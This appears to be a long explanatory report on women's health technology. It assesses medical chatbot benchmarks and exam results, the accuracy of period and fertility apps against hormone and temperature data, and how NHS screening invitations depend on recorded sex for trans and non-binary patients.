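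Gruber and colleagues then asked all 13 models the 96 questions, and about 60% of the 1,248 answers failed. GPT-5 did best, failing 47% of the questions, and Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, did worst, failing 73%. The newer GPT-5.1 failed 54%, but with only 96 questions, the difference from GPT-5 could be due to chance.

### Why the failure rate rose to 60%

The failure rate roughly doubled between the two rounds because the second round used only questions that a model had already got wrong. Suppose experts write 200 questions, 50 of them hard, and every model gets 80% of the hard questions and 10% of the easier ones wrong. In the first round, the models would fail 40 hard questions and 15 easier ones, or 27.5%. If the experts kept only those 55 questions and asked them again, the models would fail about 34, or 61%.

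The models in this example are no worse in the second round, but most of the easier questions are gone. The invented numbers give failure rates close to the real ones, so question selection alone could explain the whole increase in the failure rate.

Even the first-round rate of 27.8% is a poor guide to everyday use, because the experts deliberately wrote about situations where care differs for women. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University says in *AI chatbots miss urgent issues in queries about women's health* that the questions were not meant to represent what patients or doctors usually ask. Cecula notes in *Are we evaluating LLMs properly, especially for women’s health?* that clinicians wrote the patients' questions, so they may not resemble what patients type.

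Chatbots have done better on more routine questions. *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology* tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on five common pregnancy topics, including nausea and gestational diabetes. ChatGPT's answers were accurate on all five topics, and Gemini's were accurate on all but prenatal blood tests.

### One error, one grader

The second round also used a narrower marking rule, under which the grader could fail an answer only if it repeated the exact error the expert had found in the first round. An answer that accounted for the heart patient's pregnancy but gave a dangerous dose of another drug would have passed. The share of these answers with any error was therefore probably higher than 60%, although models fail less often than that on ordinary questions.

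One person with a doctorate in clinical sciences graded all 1,248 answers. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and without a second grader they could not measure how often another specialist would have disagreed. Some disagreement is likely even on simpler tasks. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test based on obstetric and gynaecological records, three resident doctors checked the official answers to 100 questions and all reached the same verdict on 90.

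A much smaller study, *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, used a safer grading method. Three experts graded answers about periods that stop because of stress, weight loss or heavy exercise, without knowing which model had written each answer, and a fourth settled disagreements. ChatGPT 4.0, an older model, accurately answered nine of the 11 patient questions.

The Women's Health Benchmark's first three authors work for Lumos AI, which helps other companies evaluate and improve their models. Lumos AI could gain business from evidence that models need more testing, and its staff also trained the experts and routinely reviewed their submissions. This makes independent checking more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

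Lumos AI labels its public file a subset of the benchmark. In *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, Ren (2026) added 20 questions from the benchmark to a larger collection on maternal and reproductive health. If those 20 are the only public questions, outside researchers cannot repeat most of the test.

### Missed urgency

Nine of the 96 questions had originally drawn an answer that failed to recognise an emergency. Gruber and colleagues call missed urgency a universal weakness of the models. Their text does not give the failure rate for these questions, but it gives the lowest rate for any type of error (49.5%, for missing critical information) and the two highest (69.2% for outdated guidelines and 76.3% for incorrect treatment advice). The rate for missed urgency must lie between 49.5% and 69.2%, so the models repeated this error about half the time or more. With only nine questions, one or two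 unusually hard ones could change the rate substantially.

One scenario involved a woman who had a headache and had recently given birth. An answer failed if it did not immediately raise the possibility of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure that can begin during pregnancy or after delivery. Chen considers this standard overly conservative. Most headaches after birth have less serious causes, and a chatbot that treated every one as an emergency would send many women to hospital unnecessarily. But advising the woman to have her blood pressure checked promptly takes little effort, and untreated preeclampsia can cause seizures or a stroke, so it seems reasonable to expect a chatbot to mention the condition.

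### WHBench

For *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) worked with clinicians and the fertility company Dandi Fertility to write 47 scenarios on ten topics, each aimed at a mistake that language models tend to make. They did not select the questions by first testing which ones models got wrong. One scenario is about contraception for a woman taking carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug that makes some hormonal contraceptives less effective. Four to six experts wrote separate reference answers to each question. Most of the panel worked in women's health, but it also included orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training.

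In March 2026, the team asked each of 22 models every question three times. The models could not look anything up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded each answer against 23 criteria, such as whether the main conclusion was right, whether the dose was accurate and whether the answer cited guidelines. The team instructed Claude to mark a criterion as failed unless the answer clearly met it.

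An answer could gain up to 92 points or lose up to 58. The team converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100%, on which a total of zero points became 39%. They counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 80%. They also recorded whether an answer was potentially harmful because it contained unsafe advice or left out something needed for safety. The table shows the top four models and two of the weaker ones.

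| Model | Average score | Answers counted as correct | Answers with potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 35.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 22.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.8% | 21.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.7% | 25.5% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.6% | 1.4% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 1.4% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same average score, but GPT-5.4 gave potentially harmful answers far more often. Contraception was the hardest topic overall, but it had only five questions.

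These scores are hard to interpret because Maurya and colleagues do not report how the experts' own reference answers would have scored. Those answers averaged 94 words, which leaves little room for doses, follow-up, guidelines and the other items in the marking scheme, so a good doctor's short answer might well have fallen below 80%.

The grading was also inconsistent. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers as a check, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether an answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect in 51.6% of cases. The two graders ranked the 22 models in a very similar order (correlation 0.92), which supports the broad split between strong and weak models but does not show which of the leading models is best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had graded its own answers and those of another Anthropic model, and these two models ranked in the top two. It graded without the models' names but could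 still have favoured answers written in a style like its own.

WHBench is weak evidence against the finding on missed urgency. Its models met the urgency criterion in 88.7 to 100% of answers, but the team had told every model to flag urgent conditions, so the results are a poor measure of how well models recognise an emergency without a reminder. Most of the 47 questions also involved no emergency, and only two specifically tested missed urgency, one about a fever after egg retrieval and the other about severe preeclampsia.

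### What WHBench counts as equity

Two of the 23 criteria concern equity. The first is whether an answer takes account of social conditions that affect health, such as income, insurance and access to care. Pass rates ranged from 0.7% to 19.1%, the lowest for any criterion. The second is whether the answer avoids biased language, and pass rates ranged from 78.0% to 92.9%. Maurya and colleagues conclude that models are better at avoiding biased wording than at including social conditions in their advice.

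The first result is less alarming than it looks because the criterion apparently applied to every question; the percentages match a count over all 141 answers from each model. One question asked for the diagnostic criteria for polycystic ovary syndrome, which would give a doctor little reason to discuss insurance. Four of the 47 questions specifically targeted health equity, so a model that discussed social conditions only in those four would score 8.5%. A fairer test would apply the criterion only where social conditions should change the advice.

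The two grading models also agreed on equity only slightly more than expected by chance. All the scenarios concern women's health, so neither criterion can show whether a model gives women worse advice than men.

### The same models on specialist exams

Results on multiple-choice exams look very different. *Performance of Large Language Models on Board-Style Obstetrics and Gynecology Questions* (Yates, Mathew and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on 300 questions from an American study series. Claude 3.5 answered 76% correctly, ChatGPT-4 70% and Llama 3.1 67%. American resident doctors averaged 66%, though on a different exam.

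Newer models have done much better. In *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Wielochowska, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Polish specialist exam in obstetrics and gynaecology, and it got 115 of 119 questions right. The best of the 111 doctors taking the exam for the first time got 109, and the average was 88.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also took both women's health benchmarks and, for *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Japan's general medical licensing exam.

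| Test | Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro's result |
|---|---|---|
| Polish obstetrics and gynaecology exam | Multiple choice | 96.6% correct |
| Japanese general medical exam | Multiple choice | 97.2% correct |
| Women's Health Benchmark | Open, chosen because a model had failed | 46.9% passed |
| WHBench | Open, graded on 23 criteria | Average score of 35.3% |

Part of the gap comes from the question format. Multiple-choice questions list the right answer and usually supply the facts needed to choose it, while open questions require the model to identify which facts matter and what else the patient needs to know. Only 12 of the 119 Polish questions described a patient. Gemini answered 11 of those correctly, so it could handle patient cases as well as factual questions when it had options to choose from.

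Gemini 2.5 Pro's WHBench score may also reflect a technical problem. The model tied for third place on the Women's Health Benchmark but came second to last on WHBench, well below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Maurya and colleagues limited the length of each response. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, and if that reasoning counted towards the limit, some answers could have stopped partway through. The model never passed the criterion on follow-up and monitoring, which usually come at the end of an answer.

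### Newer models and developers' replies

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.5 Instant also missed fewer warning signs or necessary referrals than those physicians did. The comparison covered 3,500 answers, and OpenAI chose the conversations and the measures.

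Ren found that about 24% of the conversations in HealthBench, one of OpenAI's main health tests, concern maternal, newborn, child, sexual or reproductive health. OpenAI did not publish separate results for women's health or for women and men, but it could probably do so without collecting much new data.

No developer appears to have replied publicly to either women's health benchmark, but their replies to other health studies suggest what they might say. When researchers criticised a ChatGPT tool for missing emergencies, OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that their study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT for health. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI said newer models were significantly better than the one in another study. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its policy requires a qualified professional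 to review AI-assisted diagnosis and patient care. That policy does little to protect a woman who asks a chatbot about her symptoms at home.

Web access may correct some of a model's outdated answers. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on Australian clinical policy. All ten improved with live web search, reaching 84 to 95% accuracy. They improved even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or from another country. The WHBench models might therefore have done better with a search tool.

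### Whether poor answers show gender bias

In April 2026 The Eve Appeal, a British cancer charity, published *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms*, which reports a test of ChatGPT with 25 scenarios about these cancers. When the testers described bloating that had lasted more than three weeks, a leading symptom of ovarian cancer, ChatGPT recommended seeing a doctor but did not mention ovarian cancer, and it kept offering advice on diet and irritable bowel syndrome. It also said that women in England aged 25 to 49 are invited to cervical screening every three years, although the interval had changed to five years in 2025.

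These mistakes could harm women, but they do not show that ChatGPT treats women worse than men. It might be just as likely to overlook a rare cancer in a man with vague symptoms. The charity did not compare answers for women and men, and neither benchmark included such a comparison.

Chatbots also do badly on hard health questions that aren't specific to women. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts found problems with 49.6% of answers in a test on general health topics. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's health tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. These included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes that affects both sexes.

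Models give outdated advice, such as an old screening interval, across medicine and not only in women's health. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models old recommendations together with evidence from updated guidelines that were not specific to women. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully applied it in 77.9%.

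The exam results show no gap either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on the Polish gynaecology exam as on the Japanese general exam. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the exams differ in difficulty and both scores are close to the maximum. Cecula notes that medical benchmarks rarely report results by the patient's sex, so a gap on more realistic questions could easily go unnoticed.

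For conditions that both sexes can have, researchers could ask chatbots counterfactual pairs of questions, which differ only in the patient's sex, and have clinicians grade the accuracy of both answers without knowing which patient was the woman. *Chatbots and Diabetes* tried a limited version of this, asking four chatbots about diabetes in a woman and in a man. The answers averaged 315 words for the woman and 328 for the man, a difference that could easily be chance. Answers of equal length can still differ greatly in quality, and four pairs are too few to rule out a meaningful difference.

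Conditions that only one sex can have need a different study design. Researchers could ask chatbots about pairs of women's and men's conditions that are similar in rarity, seriousness and how recently their guidelines changed, such as ovarian and testicular cancer or female and male infertility. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* tests chatbots on male infertility, but its scores can't be meaningfully compared with those from a separate study of women because the questions and graders differ.

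The same experts would need to write both sets of questions, and graders would need to apply the same standard to both. The comparison should include every question, as in the first round of the Women's Health Benchmark, because keeping only the questions that models failed would hide how often they answered correctly in each set. With 345 questions in each set and failure rates near 28%, the measured gap would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

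Doctors should answer the same questions as the chatbot, to help show whether a gap in its scores is specific to the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 80% of questions about men's health and 70% of those about women's health. If doctors score 85% and 75%, the equal gap could mean that the women's health questions were harder or that there is less medical research on those conditions. If doctors score 80% on both sets, the chatbot has a weakness on women's conditions that the doctors do not share. An equal gap would not prove the chatbot fair, because it learned partly from text that doctors wrote and could have picked up the same blind spots.

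## Period and fertility apps compared with real cycles

Judging a chatbot's answer takes an expert, but a cycle app gives a date that researchers can check against a hormone test or an ultrasound scan of the ovaries. Several teams have done this, mostly in people with fairly predictable cycles.

### How an app arrives at a date

A menstrual cycle runs from the first day of one period to the day before the next. Ovulation, the release of an egg, happens somewhere in between. Sperm can survive for up to five days and the egg for about one, so the fertile window is the day of ovulation and the five days before it.

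In *Plausibility of Menstrual Cycle Apps Claiming to Support Conception*, Freis, Freundl-Schütt and colleagues (2018) entered test cycles into 12 apps to find out how they predict fertile days. The six calendar apps, which included Flo and Clue, seemed to average the user's past cycle lengths to predict the next period, count back about 14 days to place ovulation, and mark several days around it as fertile. After nine cycles of 28 days, two of these apps put ovulation on day 14 and four put it on day 15.

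If a user forgets to log a period, an app records two 28-day cycles as one of 56 days, which can badly distort the average cycle length. When Freis and colleagues entered a 56-day cycle after three normal ones, five of the apps did not change the predicted ovulation day. Period Tracker Deluxe moved it from day 15 to day 24 and kept it there for the next two 28-day cycles.

Body readings add information about the current cycle. Before ovulation, rising oestrogen changes the cervical mucus so that sperm can survive in it, a sign that the fertile window has opened. Luteinising hormone (LH) then surges, and a home urine test can detect the surge about a day before ovulation. After ovulation, progesterone raises body temperature slightly.

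The temperature rise comes last, so it confirms ovulation only when the fertile window is closing or has closed. An app that relies on temperature therefore has to forecast the next window from earlier cycles. In one of the 2018 test cycles, the most fertile days were 17 to 22. Natural Cycles, a temperature app, predicted days 14 to 17, and its competitor Ovy predicted days 9 to 14. Both apps had little cycle history and have probably changed since, but newer temperature devices also have to forecast from earlier cycles.

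### Ten apps and five profiles

*Period tracker applications* (Worsfold, Marriott and colleagues, 2021) tested ten popular period trackers in the summer of 2020. The researchers built five user profiles from the records of people using Clearblue home ovulation tests, entered five cycles for each profile, and compared the apps' predictions with the actual sixth cycle. Two of the four researchers worked for SPD, which sells the Clearblue tests, an alternative to calendar predictions.

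One app gave no ovulation date, so there were 36 predictions for the four profiles with fairly regular cycles. Three were exactly right, nine were a day early, and the other 24 (67%) were two to nine days early.

These results are dated because the apps are now more than six years older. A simple rule that averages the lengths of the earlier cycles, rounds to a whole day and subtracts 14 helps to explain why the apps' predictions were too early. The table applies this rule to the same five profiles. The rule is an illustration and is not the code of any app.

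| Profile | Earlier cycles (days) | Average | Ovulation by the rule | Ovulation in the profile | Fertile days missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 28 every time | 28 | Day 14 | Day 16 | 2 of 6 |
| Short | 22, 23, 25, 21, 22 | 23 | Day 9 | Day 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Medium | 27, 29, 26, 28, 30 | 28 | Day 14 | Day 17 | 3 of 6 |
| Long | 36, 32, 33, 31, 29 | 32 | Day 18 | Day 20 | 2 of 6 |
| Irregular | 31, 39, 30, 27, 34 | 32 | Day 18 | Day 14 | 4 of 6 |

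For the first four profiles, the rule predicts ovulation two to four days early. Part of the error comes from assuming that ovulation occurs 14 days before the next period. In *Real-world menstrual cycle characteristics of more than 600,000 menstrual cycles*, Bull, Rowland and colleagues (2019) analysed records from Natural Cycles, where several of them worked. The cycles averaged 29.3 days, with ovulation on about day 17 and 12.4 days between ovulation and the next period. Subtracting 14 from 29.3 puts ovulation on about day 15, more than a day and a half too early.

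The textbook 28-day cycle is also uncommon. In the Natural Cycles data, 13% of cycles lasted 28 days, which Worsfold and colleagues mistakenly cite as 13% of women. *Menstrual Cycle Length and Patterns in a Global Cohort of Women* reports that 16% of 1.6 million Flo users had a median cycle of 28 days, although many others were within a day or two of that.

Replacing day 14 with a better estimate would improve predictions only up to a point. In data from more than 75,000 users of a home ovulation test, day 15 was the most common day of ovulation in a 28-day cycle, but it accounted for only 27% of those cycles, so an app that always picked the most common day would be exactly right about a quarter of the time. The ten apps did worse, at 8%, but no calendar app could have come close to 100%.

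### The irregular profile

The long and irregular profiles have the same average cycle length, so the rule puts ovulation on day 18 for both. For the irregular profile, it marks days 13 to 18 as fertile. But ovulation came on day 14, so the true window was days 9 to 14, and the rule misses four of those six days. Most of the real apps were also late for this profile, by up to seven days.

The consequences depend on whether the user wants to conceive. According to Freis and colleagues, the chance of conceiving is highest in the two or three days before ovulation, at 20 to 30%. A woman trying to conceive would still have been told to have sex on day 13, one of her best days. A woman avoiding pregnancy would have treated days 11 and 12 as safe, though they were among the riskiest in the cycle.

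Traditional calendar methods reduce this risk by using the whole range of past cycles instead of the average. The irregular profile's shortest earlier cycle was 27 days and its longest was 39, so ovulation could fall anywhere from day 13 to day 25. The fertile window would then run from day 8 to day 25. That window includes all six fertile days, but someone preventing pregnancy would have to avoid unprotected sex for 18 days, and the window would be of little help to someone trying to conceive.

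A single fertile window can't work well both for conceiving and for avoiding pregnancy. The interview study *A good little tool to get to know yourself a bit better* recommends letting users adjust an app to their own goals, since people avoiding pregnancy are likely to prefer a window that is too long. Half of the apps in the 2020 test showed a seven-day window for every profile.

### What sensors add

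*Mobile Apps for Women's Physiology Tracking* (Cedro and Glinkowski, November 2026), a review of 40 studies published between 2013 and 2025, concludes that apps using body readings predict ovulation better than apps using dates alone. In one study, a device that recorded wrist temperature, pulse and breathing identified the fertile window with 90% accuracy. In another, a wearable reached 88.1%, compared with 76.8% for a calendar method.

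If these percentages count days, as seems likely, they are less impressive than they sound. In a 28-day cycle with six fertile days, an app that marked no days as fertile would be right on 22 days, or 79% of the time, which is slightly better than the calendar method. Sensitivity, here the share of fertile days that an app identifies, would be more useful to users. Results were also lower on a stricter measure. In another small study in the review, the predicted window fell within the biological one in 12 to 38% of cycles.

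The participants were often people whose cycles were easier to track. The 90% figure comes from people who wore the device as instructed, and the 88.1% figure from a small group with regular cycles. *The Accuracy of Wrist Skin Temperature in Detecting Ovulation* analysed 57 women aged 18 to 35, three-quarters of them white. Cedro and Glinkowski also found that most studies relied on self-reported data, largely from people in rich countries who were comfortable with technology.

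Oura, which sells a ring that measures skin temperature, has published results for people with irregular cycles. In *Oura Ring as a Tool for Ovulation Detection*, Thigpen, Patel and Zhang (2025), all company employees, compared the ring with a calendar method in 1,155 cycles. They took the day after a user's last positive LH test as the day of ovulation. The table covers the 975 cycles for which they could measure how much the user's cycle length usually varied from cycle to cycle.

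| Usual change in cycle length | Cycles | Calendar: average error | Calendar: within 2 days | Ring: average error | Ring: within 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 days | 648 | 2.5 days | 56% | 1.2 days | 88% |
| 4 to 7 days | 210 | 3.5 days | 44% | 1.2 days | 91% |
| More than 7 days | 117 | 6.6 days | 33% | 1.5 days | 82% |

The calendar method's error was more than twice as large for users with the most irregular cycles as for those with the most regular, while the ring's error hardly changed. This is good evidence that temperature can be used to date ovulation in irregular cycles. The results also show how large the problem in the worked example can be, because the calendar method's error of 6.6 days is longer than the fertile window.

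But the calendar method can predict the day of ovulation in advance, whereas the ring's algorithm estimates it from a temperature rise that has already happened. The table therefore doesn't show how well the ring would forecast the next fertile window. Most of the variation in cycle length comes before ovulation, so knowing exactly when a user with irregular cycles ovulated last month is little help in predicting when she will ovulate this month.

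Temperature should be more useful for predicting periods, because it rises about 12 days before the next one. Newer models combine it with other signals. *FemWear* (2026) describes a model for women's wearables that improved some predictions of periods, symptoms, mood and sleep. In a stricter test that separated participants, positive trends remained for the start of a period and for cramps. This is promising but is not evidence that the model can predict ovulation.

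### Irregular cycles, polycystic ovary syndrome and perimenopause

The share of users with irregular cycles depends on the definition. Li, Urteaga and colleagues (2020) studied 378,694 Clue users in *Characterizing physiological and symptomatic variation in menstrual cycles using self-tracked mobile-health data*. For 7.7% of them, consecutive cycles typically differed in length by more than nine days. The researchers chose users aged 21 to 33 because cycles vary less at those ages, so the share among all users is probably higher. A US study with a different definition found irregular cycles in 22% of participants.

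Users with highly variable cycles supplied 3.7% of the cycles in the Clue data, about half their share of the users. They logged a median of five cycles each, compared with 11 for everyone else. Longer cycles explain some of this, and people may also give up on an app that keeps getting their dates wrong. A model trained to reduce its average error per cycle would give these users about half the weight they would have if every user counted equally.

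Some developers warn users about the problem. Zhu, Sanches and colleagues (2025), in *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies*, found that Clue advised people with varying cycles to consider turning off its predictions. Clue listed teenagers, people over 45, people who had recently been pregnant and people with conditions such as polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder that often disrupts ovulation. A warning is better than a wrong date presented as certain, but users who follow it lose the function that many of them downloaded the app for.

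Clue also recommended hiding irregular cycles to improve its results. This makes sense if a cycle only looks long because the user forgot to log a period. But if the cycle was real, hiding it makes the user's history look more regular than it was, and the next prediction more certain than it should be.

PCOS makes apps harder to test as well as less accurate. Some people with the condition have constantly high or fluctuating LH levels, which *Digitally Enabled AI-Interpreted Salivary Ferning–Based Ovulation Prediction* reports can cause false positives on home LH tests. Both wearable studies with accuracy near 90% used LH tests as the reference for measuring accuracy, as did Oura. Researchers would therefore need both more participants with PCOS and a better reference, such as repeated ultrasound scans.

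Oura's study did not record who had PCOS or any other cycle disorder, and Thigpen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the ring's dates for people with these conditions. People with PCOS often have cycles without ovulation, but the study included only cycles in which the user had logged a positive LH test, so it cannot show how often the ring would report an ovulation that never happened. The wrist temperature study included 23 cycles in which every LH test was negative, but these came from only 18 women.

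There is a similar gap for perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before periods stop. In the Natural Cycles data, cycle lengths varied less as users approached 40, then increasingly more up to 45, the oldest age in the study. In Oura's 56 cycles from users aged 44 and over, the ring dated ovulation to within two days in 91% of cycles, compared with 34% for the calendar method. All of these cycles again had a positive LH test, so they leave out the cycles without ovulation that become more common at this stage.

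Cedro and Glinkowski tabulate no accuracy results specific to PCOS or perimenopause. There is fairly strong evidence that calendar predictions get worse as cycles become less regular. Little is known about how well sensors work for the people who need them most.

### Unintended pregnancy

Tracking apps may promise more than they deliver and could even harm women, according to an October 2026 analysis in *The BMJ* reported by Simon (2026) in *Alarm over menstrual tracking apps*. Unintended pregnancy is the most serious of the possible harms and, at least for apps sold as contraceptives, the one researchers have measured best.

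Studies usually give two failure rates. Perfect use counts pregnancies among people who followed the method correctly, and typical use counts pregnancies among everyone, including those who had unprotected sex on days marked as fertile. The Pearl Index expresses either rate as pregnancies per 100 women in a year. Cedro and Glinkowski report these results:

| App and study | Data used | Perfect use | Typical use |
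|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Cycles, UK users | Temperature, dates, optional LH tests | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Natural Cycles, US users | Temperature, dates, optional LH tests | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Dot | Dates only | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The Natural Cycles figures are Pearl Index values and the Dot figures are percentages, so they are only roughly comparable. Measured as a percentage, about 7% of Natural Cycles users became pregnant within 13 cycles of typical use. In French estimates, first-year failure rates are about 1% for intrauterine devices, 8% for fertility awareness methods in general and 10% for withdrawal.

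An app using only dates was able to do about as well as one using temperature because a contraceptive app can avoid calling fertile days safe without knowing the day of ovulation. It can mark many extra days as fertile, though the user then has more days on which to abstain or use a condom. A period tracker with a seven-day window does not have this margin, so the failure rates of contraceptive apps cannot be used to judge how safe it would be to rely on a period tracker.

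The gap between perfect and typical use suggests that many of the pregnancies came from sex on days the app had marked as fertile, not from wrong dates. The people in these studies had chosen the method and entered their own data, and many dropped out. The review gives no separate failure rates for users with irregular cycles. These users plausibly have higher failure rates, particularly with apps that use a narrow fertile window, but nobody appears to have measured this.

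The British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, recorded which contraceptives its patients in England and Wales were using when they conceived. The share using fertility awareness methods rose from 0.4% in 2018 (129 of 33,495 patients) to 2.5% in 2023 (1,364 of 55,055), according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Hormone hesitancy*.

Wider use of the methods could explain that sixfold rise, even if their failure rate stayed the same. The category also includes people who did not use an app, and Cosmos' *Contraception methods changing among UK abortion patients* notes that the charity's share of all abortions grew over the period, so its mix of patients may have changed. The researchers call for further investigation of a possible link, according to BMJ Group's *Use of the Pill/implants has given way to fertility awareness methods* (2025).

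*Low fertility awareness and associated factors* (Holmdahl Arciniegas and Makenzius, 2025) reports a Swedish survey of 623 women seeking abortions in 2021, which counted apps separately from other methods. Thirty-seven women (5.9%) said they were using an app such as Natural Cycles when they conceived, 56 (9%) said they were using a calendar method, and 43% had used no method. The survey confirms that some app users have unintended pregnancies, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many Swedish women were using apps.

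### Trying to conceive

A wrong window could also delay a wanted pregnancy. Freis and colleagues argue that an error of a few days might be worse than having sex at random times, because a couple may save sex for days when conception is unlikely. For the short profile in the table above, the rule's window would end four days before ovulation.

The available evidence suggests that cycle apps help the average user conceive. In one study in the 2026 review, people who used them had a 12 to 20% higher chance of conceiving in each cycle. The researchers did not know when participants had sex, and app users may be trying harder in other ways, so the apps may not account for the whole difference. A benefit is still plausible because many people know little about their own fertile days. In an Australian study of 282 fertility patients, most believed that they had timed sex correctly, but only 12%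 could identify the fertile window.

Even if apps help people conceive sooner on average, they could delay pregnancy for those with irregular cycles. To test this, researchers would need to compare time to pregnancy between people with irregular cycles who use an app and those who do not. Couples can avoid most of this risk by having sex every one to two days throughout the cycle, which the American Society for Reproductive Medicine has recommended.

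### Anxiety and self-doubt

Users in several studies described frustration or anxiety when a period did not arrive on the predicted date, and Cedro and Glinkowski found this particularly among people with irregular cycles. It is uncertain how common these reactions are, because researchers often recruited volunteers through social media, which may attract people with strong opinions.

Many apps now also predict moods and symptoms. For *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women aged 18 to 35 in northern and central Europe. Several felt that a prediction affected their mood, and one compared the predictions to a horoscope. When a prediction did not match how they felt, most questioned themselves, and only two doubted the app.

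One woman changed the dates of her past periods until the app's mood predictions fitted her better. If others do the same, developers may be training models on dates that users changed in response to earlier predictions. Another woman deliberately left out some information because of privacy worries, which can also distort the data.

The four researchers then used apps themselves for eight weeks. Three of them noticed symptoms, including headaches and cramps, soon after the app had predicted them. They could not tell whether the app had been right, drawn their attention to mild sensations, or caused the symptoms by suggestion. A trial that randomly hid predictions from some users could help separate these explanations.

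The apps were a poor fit for the three researchers without regular cycles. One has PCOS, and her apps kept labeling her period "late" even in a mode for irregular periods. She preferred Stardust's plainer wording, which sometimes gave only the day of her cycle. Another was in perimenopause, and Clue's perimenopause mode kept predicting that her next period was about to start, although she had none during the study. The third had been through menopause and got no predictions or personal advice from an app designed for menopause.

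These diaries come from a few specialists who had already formed their main ideas from the interviews, so they can't show how common such experiences are. But they do reveal faults that developers could fix easily. For example, an app could replace "12 days late" with "day 40" without having to improve its predictions.

### Trans and non-binary users

Much of the research on trans and non-binary users concerns how apps look and the assumptions built into them. In 2017, *Examining Menstrual Tracking to Inform the Design of Personal Informatics Tools* analysed app reviews and found 44 that objected to feminine design, such as pink screens and flowers, and 13 that praised it. Many of the objectors may not have been trans, since some women also found the style condescending.

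More recent work finds that the problem persists. *Motivations for Use, User Experience and Quality of Reproductive Health Mobile Applications*, a 2025 review, describes apps designed as if users were cisgender and heterosexual. Bucher, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of menstrual health apps’ functionality, inclusiveness, and health education information*, examined 14 free apps in late 2022 and early 2023. Seven used gender-neutral pronouns or no pronouns. One had an LGBTQ+ option during set-up, and two had content for LGBTQ+ users.

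Gender-neutral wording would not make an app's predictions fit someone taking hormones. Testosterone usually stops periods but does not reliably prevent ovulation. A trans man taking it may therefore be able to become pregnant even with no recent period for a calendar app to count from. Based on Clue's design and documentation, Zhu and colleagues expect its model to work poorly for people on hormone therapy that disrupts the cycle, but they did not test its predictions on these users.

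Testing how accurate calendar predictions are for trans and non-binary users requires knowing which users are trans or non-binary. Clue did not require users to state their gender, which is considerate but meant that Li and colleagues could not compare these groups in their data. In the US study that found irregular cycles in 22% of participants, 99% of the 267,209 participants identified as women, leaving roughly 2,700 others. Even if only some of them were trans or non-binary, that could be enough for the test, provided the study also recorded who was taking hormones.

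The exclusion of trans and non-binary people from the design of these apps is therefore well documented, but its effect on their health is not. Users who feel that an app is not meant for them may stop using it and lose a record of bleeding or pain to show a doctor. A more serious risk is that someone on testosterone may see no predicted fertile window and conclude that they cannot get pregnant. Both outcomes are plausible, but measuring them would require following trans and non-binary users over time.

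## Trans and non-binary patients in health records and screening systems

Screening software usually has only the sex marker to indicate whether someone has a cervix, whereas a cycle app can ask its user about testosterone or a hysterectomy. Laboratories use the same marker to choose the normal range for a test, and hospital software can use it to select which recommendations to show a doctor. Relying on the marker works for most patients but fails for many trans and non-binary people, and sometimes for women who have had an organ removed.

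### Whom the NHS invites

In England, screening invitations depend on whether a patient's general practitioner (GP) has registered them as female or male. *NHS population screening*, guidance the NHS updated in December 2025, explains how this affects four programmes. One looks for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst and is far more common in older men.

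| Programme | Who gets an automatic invitation | Who can miss a useful invitation | Who can get one they don't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical | People registered as female, 25 to 64 | Trans men with a cervix registered as male | Trans women registered as female |
| Breast | People registered as female, 50 to 70 | Trans men with breast tissue, and trans women on long-term hormones, if registered as male | Trans men registered as female who have no breast tissue left |
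| Aneurysm | People registered as male, at 65 | Trans women registered as female | Trans men registered as male |
| Bowel | Everyone aged 50 to 74 | Nobody, as far as the marker goes | Nobody, as far as the marker goes |

Changing the marker can therefore give a patient access to one screening programme they need and remove them from another. A trans woman who registers as female starts getting breast screening invitations, which are useful because long-term hormones can raise her risk of breast cancer. She also stops being invited to aneurysm screening, although her risk is the same as a man's. A trans man registered as male cannot have a mammogram through the breast screening programme, so his GP has to refer him to a hospital.

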